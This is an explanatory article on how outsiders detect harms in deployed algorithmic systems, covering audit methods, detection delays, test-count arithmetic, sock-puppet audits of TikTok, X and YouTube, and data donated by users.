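# How outsiders detect harms in deployed algorithmic systems and how long it takes

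## Who counts as an outsider and how detection delay is measured

An algorithmic system is a process in which software ranks, scores, recommends or writes something that people then act on. Examples include social media feeds, search engines, chatbots and the fraud scores used by benefits agencies. Some of these systems harm people after their release, and their operators, the companies or agencies that run them, seldom announce it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 harmful AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

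Journalists, academics, campaign groups and users have found many such harms without the operator's help. Researchers call the systematic version of this work algorithm auditing. The name comes from "audit studies" in social science, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers equivalent job applications under names that signalled different races. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed applying the same method to internet platforms.

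Detecting harms from outside is hard because only the operator has logs covering everyone, while each user sees one screen. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) described "experience cocoons", in which each person using a personalised service sees something that differs by an unknown amount from what others see, and usually nobody else is watching. With newspapers and television, anyone could look at the front page, and audience-research firms could survey who read or watched what, but Bodo and colleagues found nothing comparable for personalised media. The material also changes constantly and vanishes quickly, a difficulty central to *Auditing Algorithms*, a guide to the field by Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021).

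Many harms are also invisible to any one person. A woman who never receives an advert for a well-paid job cannot notice its absence. The harm exists only as a difference between the adverts that thousands of women and thousands of men received. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which draws on seven years of running a public catalogue of AI harms, counts such dispersed effects among the most pressing to identify and the most difficult to analyse.

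### Outsiders and insiders

An outsider is a person or body that neither builds nor runs the system and has no routine access to its internal data. Professional auditors use somewhat different categories, which Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Outsider Oversight*: a company's own staff conduct a first-party audit, a contractual partner (or someone the partner hires) conducts a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. The paper also distinguishes internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the operator, from external oversight, by people with no such tie.

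Paid consultants are hard to classify. Some writers would call a consultant's audit "third party", although the company chose and pays the consultant. If routine access is the test, a consultant who works from the company's logs is an insider for the length of the contract, and so is an employee who leaks a file. Outsiders include a regulator who has to demand each document, an academic who obtains one dataset through a legal procedure, and a reporter who publishes a leaked file. The distinction matters because an operator can decide what an internal audit examines and whether anyone else reads it. Raji and colleagues point to technology companies that reportedly blocked or suppressed their own researchers' warnings.

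### The methods and what they leave out

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for an algorithm audit. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, revised the list and used it to sort 62 published studies. His version has become a common reference:

- Code audit: researchers obtain the program and analyse it (4 studies).
- Direct scrape: researchers collect outputs by repeated automated queries (30 studies).
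- Sock puppet: researchers run programs that impersonate users and record what the system shows them (12 studies).
- Carrier puppet: the impersonated users also affect the live system, and the effects may reach real people, as when researchers buy real adverts to learn who receives them (3 studies).
- Crowdsourced audit: researchers recruit real people to test the system (16 studies).

The counts add up to 65 because three studies combined two methods. Bandy credits all five definitions to Sandvig and colleagues, but the carrier puppet is not in their paper. It replaces their "noninvasive user audit", in which people answer questions about their ordinary use of a service or share records of it. Sandvig and colleagues distrusted the survey form because people misremember and misreport what they did online, but they thought browser plug-ins and saved pages might make the design work on a large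 scale. Researchers now call sharing such records data donation. It fits only under crowdsourcing in Bandy's list, even though handing over a record of what one has already seen is quite different from running a search that a researcher has prescribed.

The categories have kept changing. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 studies of online platforms and renamed the carrier puppet "repurposing", because researchers put the platform's functions to a new use. They also stopped separating sock puppets from scraping. Researchers now need browser automation even to collect results that are the same for everyone, so it is more useful to ask whether a study imitates a particular kind of user. *WEIRD Audits?* also added a category for audits that platforms run on themselves, which by definition are not done by outsiders.

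Bekavac and Mayer (2026) point out that only one of those 176 studies inspected source code. They then read the recommendation code that the social network X has published and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. Sandvig and colleagues had already doubted that anyone could predict a complex system's behaviour from its code without the data it runs on.

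Outsiders have also learned of harms through three routes that the classification leaves out: leaked documents, public records such as court rulings and the results of information requests, and legal rights of access. Bandy's review omits them because it covered academic papers and excluded journalism and books. The newest of the legal rights is in the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes Article 40 of the Act as both a legal framework and a technical pipeline through which vetted researchers can request public and non-public data. An auditor produces new evidence by testing a system, whereas people using these three routes rely on evidence that already existed, often because the operator had looked into the matter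 itself.

### Finding a harm, measuring it and proving its cause

An outsider needs one confirmed instance to find a harm, and a rate or a count of the people affected to measure it. To prove the cause, the outsider has to show that the harm would not have happened without the system, which Paeth and colleagues consider sometimes impossible, even for the operator.

Methods that are good for one of these tasks can be poor for another. Scraped pages and donated records show what a system did, but they don't come from randomized experiments. If poorer users receive worse search results, the cause may be the ranking or a difference in what they search for. Sock puppets come closer to an experiment, because researchers can create accounts that differ in one attribute and hold the rest constant. Such a test establishes that the attribute changed the output, but Bekavac and Mayer note that outside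 tests can't show why a system behaves as it does.

A sock puppet cannot show that an output injured someone, because a simulated user cannot lose a job or fall ill. Drug safety specialists face a similar problem when they receive reports of a side effect. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes one of their tools, a calculation of how probable the observed number of cases would be by chance, given how common the illness is anyway and how many patients took the drug. They may repeat the calculation with up to ten times as many cases to allow for under-reporting. An outsider studying a chatbot or a feed usually cannot do this calculation, because the number of people exposed is in the operator's logs.

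### The points on the clock

Seven dates mark the course of a harm. Launch is the day the system goes live. Onset is the date the system starts causing the harm, which may be much later, for instance after an update. The first signal is the first public report by an outsider that the harm is occurring. Documented detection is the first published evidence, with a stated method, that the system causes the harm. The other three dates are the measurement of the harm's scale, the operator's admission and the fix. These come later, though not always in that order, and an operator may fix a fault without ever admitting to it.

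The measured detection delay depends heavily on which dates are chosen. In a hypothetical case, a video app starts recommending extreme dieting videos to teenagers after a change to its ranking software.

| Point | Date | Event | Months from launch | Months from onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1 March 2023 | The app opens to the public | 0 | – |
| Onset | 1 September 2023 | An update changes the ranking | 6 | 0 |
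| First signal | 1 December 2023 | A newspaper prints a parent's complaint | 9 | 3 |
| Documented detection | 1 June 2024 | Researchers publish a test with matched accounts | 15 | 9 |
| Measurement of scale | 1 December 2024 | A study of donated records estimates how many teenagers saw the videos | 21 | 15 |
| Admission | 1 March 2025 | The company acknowledges the problem | 24 | 18 |
| Fix | 1 June 2025 | A new update stops the recommendations | 27 | 21 |

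Detection delay is the time from onset to documented detection, which is nine months in this case. Without getting any date wrong, a defender of the company could report three months by counting from onset to the newspaper story, and a critic could report 27 months by counting from launch to fix. The time to a first signal and the time to a fix therefore need separate figures.

The date of onset is seldom so clear in real cases. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which it is uncertain when the faulty algorithmic components entered the process. Often the onset can only be given as a range. Suppose nobody outside knew the date of the app's update, but an old test showed normal recommendations on 1 July 2023. Onset would then lie between that day and the newspaper story of 1 December, and the detection delay would be between six and eleven months.

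Allmendinger and colleagues provide the closest thing to a general figure. They assembled 9,001 incidents from three public databases, and the records for 4,276 of these report when the harm began. Where both dates are known, the incident's listed date is a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of cases ranges from 5 to 485 days. This interval only approximates the detection delay. A listed date may reflect a news story with no stated method behind it, and when a start date was known only to the month or year, the researchers used the first day of that period, which lengthens the interval. The figure also covers only harms that somebody noticed, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that even a database that overcounts probably gives a lower bound for most forms of harm.

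### How many tests it takes

Part of the delay is plain arithmetic. Suppose that a harm occurs in a share p of interactions. A single test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one test catches it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

To have a 95% chance of observing a harm at least once, a tester needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) tests, where p is the probability that the harm occurs in a single interaction. For small p, n is close to 3/p, so a harm that occurs once in 10,000 interactions requires about 30,000 tests.

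If the service handles 10 million interactions a day and the harm occurs in 1,000 of them, a tester who runs 500 tests a day needs about 60 days to have a 95% chance of finding it. By then the harm has occurred 60,000 times. The tester has an even chance of finding it within about 14 days, or 6,900 tests, by which time it has occurred about 14,000 times.

The figure of 60,000 does not depend on how rare the harm is. With N interactions and m tests a day, the tester needs 3/(pm) days to catch a harm that occurs pN times a day, so the total is 3N/m, which does not include p. A harm ten times as common would take only six days to catch but would occur 10,000 times a day, giving the same total. The total depends on the ratio of real traffic to tests, in this case 20,000 to one, so cheaper testing can reduce it by allowing more tests a day. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization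 Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes handing the tester's work to AI agents. If this let a tester run 5,000 tests a day instead of 500, the 60,000 occurrences would fall to 6,000.

Developers who test their own language models before release have the same sampling problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model responds harmfully once in 1,000 times, a public set of 313 harmful prompts will produce no harmful response in 73.1% of runs. Bringing that figure below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set in the comparison had 2,100.

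When n tests find no harm, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n. Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that an absence of cases does not mean a drug is free of the risk. On the example service, 30,000 tests that found no harm would be compatible with up to 1,000 harms a day.

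Measuring how often a harm occurs takes far more tests than finding one case, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of hits. The tester needs roughly 15 hits, or some 150,000 tests over 300 days, to estimate the one-in-10,000 rate to within about half its value. Estimating it to within a tenth takes about 380 hits and 21 years. Some harms exist only as a difference between groups, so no single test can count as a hit. If an advert reaches 10% of men's accounts and 8% of women's, an auditor needs about 3,200 accounts of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

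All of these figures assume that the tests resemble real use, and that assumption fails more often than any other. Suppose that the one-in-10,000 harm affects only the 1% of users who have been searching for ways to lose weight, and occurs in one of every 100 of their interactions. Test accounts without that history will never encounter it, however many tests the auditor runs. Accounts with the history would need only about 300 tests, less than a day's work. Jones and colleagues account for such differences by giving each query its own probability, so that the formula becomes 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), and they find that the few queries with the highest probabilities often account for most of the risk. A tester who knew where to look could therefore do very well with a small budget. But an outsider rarely knows what real users type or watch, and *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025)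 lists the difficulty of simulating realistic behaviour as a limitation of sock-puppet studies in general. That study avoided the problem by examining a Reddit feed that is open to everyone.

An audit's findings can also stop matching the platform as it changes. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies. The results reproduced poorly, partly because the original teams had published incomplete code and partly because TikTok had changed since. Where the earlier researchers had not released the recommended videos they collected, nobody could tell whether the algorithm had changed or only the videos available to it.

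## Test accounts that imitate users

Researchers who run a sock-puppet audit decide everything their test accounts do, so they know each account's whole history, which they never know for a real person. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which this exposed false explanations from TikTok, which had attached "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

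### Running an audit

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), a recent audit of TikTok, illustrates the steps. It examined Article 28(2) of the DSA, which bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be under 18. Profiling means automatically using personal data to infer things such as a person's interests. To make the rule testable, the researchers asked whether minors with a known interest receive more adverts about it than other minors do.

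They then planned four pairs of personas, each with a minor aged 16 or 17 and an adult aged 20 or 21 of the same sex. Each pair shared an interest in beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. The small age gap made it more likely that any difference between the feeds reflected legal status rather than generational tastes.

TikTok's only evidence of age was the date of birth entered at registration. All the accounts connected through residential internet addresses in Germany, so that TikTok would apply EU rules to them. Simulating a location takes some care, because a browser can reveal where it is really running. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) simulated American users through 100 rented residential internet addresses, matched each account's language and time zone to its address, and checked whether the browser leaked its real location.

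A new account has no history that TikTok can use to personalise its feed, so Solarova and colleagues spent a day giving each one an interest. A program searched for terms such as "skincare", and a language model judged from the descriptions which videos were relevant. The account watched relevant videos to the end, liked them and saved them, until it had watched 25 or the model had assessed 51. It then scrolled through TikTok's main feed for an hour a day for ten days in December 2025, treating relevant videos in the same way and skipping the rest. The minor's and adult's accounts in each pair ran at the same time.

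The program recorded every video, including those it skipped. Auditors prefer to record the screen because official research interfaces can return something different from what users see (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023).

The last step before the analysis was labelling. A second AI model looked at three frames from each video and sorted the videos into four classes:

- Formal adverts, which TikTok is paid to show and marks "Ad" or "Sponsored".
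- Disclosed adverts, which the creator has labelled as a paid partnership or promotional content.
- Undisclosed adverts, which promote something without any such label.
- Videos with no commercial purpose.

Two of the researchers separately checked 113 videos. One agreed with the model's labels on 102 and the other on 100. They kept six accounts after dropping the two politics accounts, whose feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics that the model labelled poorly.

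### Why a matched pair can show cause

Real teenagers and adults watch different things, so comparing their feeds could not isolate the effect of age. The two accounts in each TikTok pair differed only in date of birth, so any systematic difference between their feeds must come from that.

The measured effect of the date of birth includes all of its indirect effects. TikTok served the adult fitness account videos that averaged 14 seconds, while those served to the minor's account averaged 36 seconds. In the same ten hours, the adult account therefore played 2,341 videos and the minor's played 876, and by the end their viewing histories were quite different.

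Chance also drives accounts apart. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, planned three runs of each experiment, because YouTube gives different recommendations even to accounts that have watched the same videos in the same order. Suppose that the share of adverts varies among identical accounts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If an auditor compares two groups of k accounts, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

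5 × √(2/k) percentage points.

To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a gap between the groups would have to exceed about 14 points with one account in each group, but only just over 3 points with 20 in each. Recording more videos from the same two accounts is a poor substitute for adding accounts, because each video in a feed depends partly on the ones before it.

Location and account age affect how far a result applies. When both accounts in a pair connect from Germany, location cannot explain a difference between them, but the result may not hold in another country. A platform also needs time to learn about a new account, so a bias found on the first day may not last. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds using hundreds of new accounts. On the first day, left-leaning posts were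 22% less common in the algorithmic feed. Over the first week, the gap was 6%, which chance could explain.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

TikTok showed the six accounts 7,095 videos, and the model classed 1,346 of them as adverts. Solarova and colleagues measured profiling as the share of an account's adverts that matched its interest, minus a baseline. The baseline was the share on the same topic among adverts shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. The table combines disclosed and undisclosed adverts as "other adverts" because the law treats them alike.

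| Account | Formal adverts | Other adverts | Other adverts matching the interest | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 21 | 148 | 91.9% | 5.6% | 86.3 |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | 240 | 64.2% | 3.7% | 60.5 |
| Fitness, minor | 0 | 45 | 88.9% | 5.2% | 83.7 |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | 233 | 91.8% | 24.6% | 67.2 |
| Gaming, minor | 7 | 44 | 93.2% | 0.0% | 93.2 |
| Gaming, adult | 208 | 93 | 88.2% | 0.8% | 87.3 |

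The adult accounts received 515 formal adverts and the minors' accounts received 28. Formal adverts matched the adult accounts' interests 10 to 16 points more often than the baseline. Only four of the 28 adverts shown to minors' accounts matched, with no consistent pattern, and the researchers concluded that TikTok was complying with Article 28(2). The results are consistent with that conclusion, but 28 adverts are too few to rule out some profiling.

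The minors also received 237 other adverts. Of these, 217 matched the account's interest, and only 14 carried the creator's label. The ban covered none of them, because Article 3(r) of the DSA counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it. When a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise a cream, TikTok is not paid to promote the video, so its recommender may select it for a 16-year-old based on her interests. Other EU laws prohibit hidden marketing, but according to Solarova and colleagues, none specifically requires platforms to detect or prevent this kind of targeting.

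The researchers propose defining advertising by its commercial purpose and extending the profiling ban for minors to everything the new definition covers. They would also make platforms responsible for finding and correcting missing labels, and have auditors use test accounts to check compliance in the DSA's annual audits.

Differences of more than 80 points in all three minors' feeds are too large to be explained by chance or labelling errors, but it is less clear what they mean for how TikTok treats advertising. In two of the three pairs, the adults' other adverts matched their interests almost as closely, so the recommender probably treats minors as it treats everyone else. The published results also do not show how closely the non-commercial videos matched. TikTok may not target promotion any more precisely than the rest of the feed, because an account that likes beauty videos will receive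 more of them, and many beauty videos promote a product. The gap in the law exists either way, since minors received commercial material chosen according to their interests.

The counts of adverts are weaker evidence. The model classed 831 of the videos shown to the minor's fitness account as non-commercial. If one in ten of those labels was wrong, roughly the error rate in the manual check, the model missed about 83 adverts and found only 45. The comparison between ages also uses only one account of each kind. For the fitness accounts, adverts made up about 5% of the minor's feed and 23% of the adult's, but for the beauty accounts, the minor saw slightly more than the adult.

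The testing took ten days, and the researchers presented the results six months later, at a conference in June 2026. They could not tell when the harm began, because a test account records only what happens after it is created.

### AI agents as test users

A program that likes every fitness video imitates a person only crudely. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* used a language model, GPT-4o, to decide how each test account behaved. The researchers built 14 personas by drawing age, sex, race, education and city from US census figures, weighting the ages towards those of the platform's users. They drew each persona's political outlook from the nine types that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, uses to classify Americans. One persona was a white woman in her thirties or forties from New York State, with a bachelor's degree and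 "committed conservative" views. For each post, GPT-4o was given the persona's description and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

The design separates what a user does from what the platform can see about them. The researchers planned 80 accounts for each persona, all with the same instructions, and divided them at random into four groups of 20. One group's profile matched the persona. In each of the others they changed a single signal: the declared date of birth, the display name (which suggests a gender) or the internet address (which reveals the state). X might therefore see an account belonging to a woman in her fifties whose behaviour was still that of the younger persona. The quantity of interest is

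Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π],

where Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, s₀ and s₁ are two versions of the visible signal, and π is the rule that governs behaviour. The rule is the same on both sides, so it cannot explain the difference. The TikTok audit used the same logic with a much simpler rule and one account for each combination of age and interest.

Running the agents took a lot of work. The researchers planned 1,120 accounts, but 294 failed X's verification during creation. The remaining 826 ran between 5 and 28 November 2024, half of them for 12 days or fewer. The paper gives no budget, but the agents made 243,259 decisions, each requiring a separate call to GPT-4o, and the accounts needed residential internet addresses and an automated system for answering X's verification emails.

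Each account used both of X's feeds. On average, toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (about 5.4% of posts, compared with 3.9%). Polarising posts were 32% more common and right-leaning posts 23% more common, while left-leaning posts were not clearly more or less common. For left-leaning personas, toxic posts were 80% more common in the algorithmic feed, but for right-leaning personas there was no clear difference. Right-leaning personas also saw 17% fewer left-leaning posts in the algorithmic feed.

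Changing age, gender or location had little effect on average. Two of 18 estimates were significant at the usual threshold, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. When the researchers examined each persona separately, 26 of 252 estimates were significant before correction, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Further tests indicated that the effects differed between personas. A signal that increased a type of content for one persona could reduce it for another, so an audit that only averaged across personas would have missed these effects. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because each group had at most 20 accounts.

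Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, analysed the feeds of real American Twitter users from February 2023, before the platform became X. Right-leaning accounts also gained more visibility from the algorithm in these feeds, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for verification status, how agitating an account's posts were, and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had replied to or shared them. The agents' results show that the algorithmic feed contained more right-leaning posts, but not that X's software favours posts because of their politics.

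The agents also behaved oddly, opening the replies to 57% of posts but following an author only 13 times in total. A difference between two groups can still be valid when both behave in the same odd way. The size of the gap between the two feeds is less reliable, because the algorithmic feed had adapted to this behaviour. The paper is dated 1 July 2026, 19 months after the last session, so the automated testing accounted for very little of the delay.

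### The dispute over YouTube

In March 2018 the New York Times published "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer", a column by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. She and other critics feared that YouTube's recommendations were leading viewers step by step towards extremism.

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, carried out what they believed was the first large quantitative audit of the claim. They studied three groups of channels: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcasters who discuss contentious subjects, the more extreme "Alt-lite", and the white-supremacist "Alt-right". Comments showed that people moved between the groups. Of the people who at first commented only on the two milder groups, in 2013–2015, the researchers could still track 239,116 in 2018, and 18% of those commented on an Alt-right channel that year. The figure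 was 7% for people who had started with mainstream media channels.

The evidence about the algorithm was weaker. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who picked among them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, this viewer reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. Video recommendations almost never led to one. The simulation left out personalisation, and the researchers warned that they could not make bold claims about the algorithm's role or explain why people had moved.

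Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, added personalisation by training 100,000 automated browsers. Each browser watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds apiece, then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions. The recommendations matched the leaning and grew more extreme as the browsers followed them, most clearly for browsers trained on right-leaning videos. Haroon and colleagues argued that this isolated the algorithm's influence, because the browsers made no choices of their own after training.

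Hosseinmardi and colleagues objected that such a test doesn't compare its results with what the same person would have watched without following the recommendations. They chose 125 real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would base its recommendations to all four on the same history. One account, the control, then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three, which the researchers call counterfactual bots, chose from the recommendations. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar beside the video, one picked at random from that sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

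On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the control. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though the homepage still showed a few after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that people's own preferences mostly determined what they watched, and that, if anything, the recommender had a moderating influence.

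Both sets of results can be correct. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the pattern in a simulation. A simulated user who accepts every recommendation drifts towards extreme topics. Users who choose what they like rarely pick extreme items, and the system can respond by recommending fewer of them. A bot that accepts every recommendation therefore shows where recommendations can lead, but few people may follow that path.

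In the counterfactual bot experiment, the control account replayed videos that a real person had watched on YouTube in 2021 and 2022, and recommendations had presumably supplied some of them. The study may therefore count some of the algorithm's earlier influence as the person's own preference. This makes the experiment stronger evidence that the recommender was not pushing heavy viewers further, and weaker evidence about how they became heavy viewers.

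YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019, and said the changes had cut the time people spent watching "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period after those changes, because outsiders cannot recreate the earlier system. The alarm about YouTube steering ordinary viewers into extremism was probably overstated for the later period, and it may never be possible to tell whether it was overstated for the earlier one. The overstatement comes from treating the discovery that a path to extremist videos exists as proof that the algorithm sends people down it, a claim the 2019 audit did not make. A test with a suitable control did not appear until 2023, more than five years after Tufekci's column.

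### Bans, legal risk and regulators

Platforms try to detect and remove automated accounts, which limits the size of audits. The researchers who audited X staggered the creation of their accounts, varied the session times and added pauses between actions to resemble human browsing. Bans could also distort a comparison if they affected one group of accounts more than another, but the X accounts stayed active for about the same length of time whichever signal the researchers had changed. Haroon and colleagues avoided the problem by not logging in, which let them run 100,000 browsers. This made their audit less realistic, since Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in trials that YouTube personalised recommendations differently for logged-out viewers. A platform that recognised test accounts could also leave them running and show them less harmful content, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

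Small audits are easier to keep running but represent fewer people. Solarova and colleagues monitored their TikTok accounts continuously and paid for machines that could analyse videos in real time, which helps explain why they covered only one country for ten days. Each of their simulated teenagers had a single interest, whereas real teenagers have several.

Fake accounts usually break a platform's terms of service. Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits the breach when the research concerns systemic risks, the Act's term for society-wide dangers such as harm to minors. The provision deals with access to publicly accessible data and does not mention fake accounts, so this is an interpretation. *Auditing Recommender Systems* advises auditors to check the law in their own country first. In the United States, the researchers who studied X relied on the court decision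 in Sandvig v. Barr, a case brought by Sandvig, who co-wrote *Auditing Algorithms*. They also consulted a law clinic.

It is hard to establish how much test accounts have influenced regulators, who have other ways of checking platforms. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites findings that TikTok recommended videos related to eating disorders within minutes of an account's creation, and that in 2024 its algorithm helped make a marginal candidate prominent in Romania's election. TikTok has faced several EU enforcement actions, including proceedings over addictive design and default settings for minors, but Solarova and colleagues do not trace any of them to a sock-puppet test. The DSA also requires large platforms to pay for annual independent audits. The first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok came out in late 2024, and *Beyond the Checkbox* found that the auditors relied on methods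 from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. It proposes adding simulated users to these audits.

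## Records that users donate

A sock-puppet audit shows how a system treats an invented user. To learn what the system has shown or said to real people, researchers can ask those people for their records. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* that donated records may include private messages and go back years, and that researchers can compare them with a survey or medical assessment of the same person. The main drawback is that donors are self-selected.

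### Extensions, data files and screen recordings

Volunteers can install a browser extension, a small program that copies chosen parts of each web page as they see it, such as the order of posts in a feed or an advert that will be gone an hour later. The extension doesn't record anything from phone apps or from before it was installed. The copied pages also contain posts by people who never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studied Instagram this way, had its server delete these people's data on arrival.

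Users can also request a data file from the company and donate it. Article 15(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The file from ChatGPT contains both sides of every conversation, with the time of each message and the model used, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). Such a file can help show when a harm began because it covers the period before anyone suspected a problem. But the company decides what goes into it, and Zhao and colleagues warn that contents and formats differ between platforms and change over time. For example, a social media file may list the videos a user watched but omit recommended videos the user ignored.

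Several tools remove other people's data from these files before researchers see them. *Privacy preserving local analysis of digital trace data* (2021) introduced Port, which extracts the relevant parts on the donor's device and only then asks for consent to share them. Dona keeps the time and length of each message and discards the text, so researchers can study how evenly two people share a conversation but cannot distinguish support from hostility. When researchers need the text, they use software that replaces names and other identifiers. Boeschoten, Voorvaart and colleagues built a version that also handles images and usernames (*Automatic de-identification of Data Download Packages*, 2021).

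Screen recording, as video or frequent screenshots, works inside phone apps and preserves the layout the user saw. It misses whatever happened before the recording began or off the screen, and software must extract text from the images. It also captures incoming messages and other people's photographs, so researchers have to restrict it to certain apps and blur or crop the rest. Occasional screenshots are much less useful than a full record. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 167 people who had agreed to donate conversations with companion chatbots, and dropped 37 who had supplied only screenshots of fragments.

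### Who volunteers, and how to correct for it

Most people who could donate their records do not. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate, but only a third of those did. People who trusted researchers were more likely to finish. More people drop out when a study needs a second donation. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible people donated their ChatGPT histories, and 425 of them, or 15% of those eligible, later donated a second file.

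Entry rules narrow the group further. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded light users.

Suppose a service has a million users, and 1,000 of them donate their records. Heavy users make up 20% of all users, and 12% of them have encountered a certain harm, compared with 2% of light users. The true rate among all users is 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%. However, heavy users are more willing to donate and make up 600 of the 1,000 donors.

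| Group | Share of all users | Donors | Donors who met the harm | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20% | 600 | 72 | 1/3 | 24 |
| Light users | 80% | 400 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 80 | – | 40 |

The raw figure is 8%, twice the true rate of 4%, because donors are more likely than users overall to have met the harm. To correct it, researchers weight each donor by their group's share of all users divided by its share of donors. Heavy users are 20% of all users but 60% of donors, so each gets a weight of one third, while light users, at 80% and 40%, get a weight of two. The weighted total is 40 cases per 1,000, or 4%.

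The correction fails if the harm itself prompts people to donate. Suppose instead that 200 donors are heavy users and 800 are light, exactly as in the whole population, but that 24% of the heavy donors and 4% of the light donors have met the harm. That again makes 80 cases. Every weight is now 1, so the estimate stays at 8%. In general, the weighted estimate is

Σ W₉ r₉,

where W₉ is a group's share of all users and r₉ is the rate of harm among its donors. It is reliable only if donors and non-donors in the same group have met the harm equally often. Researchers also need to know each group's share of all users, which often only the operator knows, and no weight can represent a group without donors, such as children in a study of adults.

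*Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends giving everyone invited a questionnaire, including those who refuse to donate, to learn how donors and refusers differ. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a chatbot service, but had chat histories from only 237. The researchers used a Heckman model, which jointly estimates who donates and the outcome of interest. It can account for unmeasured differences between donors and others, but only by making assumptions about how those differences relate to the outcome.

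### Browser extensions on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram

Between July 2020 and May 2021, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to use a browser extension to flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. *YouTube Regrets* reports that 37,380 people installed the extension, but only 1,662 of them, about 4%, submitted the 3,362 reports that Mozilla analysed. Mozilla and research assistants from the University of Exeter compared the videos with YouTube's rules. Among the videos they judged unfit for YouTube or for recommendation, misinformation, especially about COVID-19, was the most common category.

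YouTube had recommended 71% of the regretted videos. DataEthics' *YouTube Regrets* notes that, according to YouTube, recommendations account for about 70% of all views, so the 71% figure alone does not show that recommended videos were worse than others. Mozilla has stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that YouTube recommended videos that appeared to break its own rules. Mozilla later used data from 22,722 people to study how much control users have over their recommendations.

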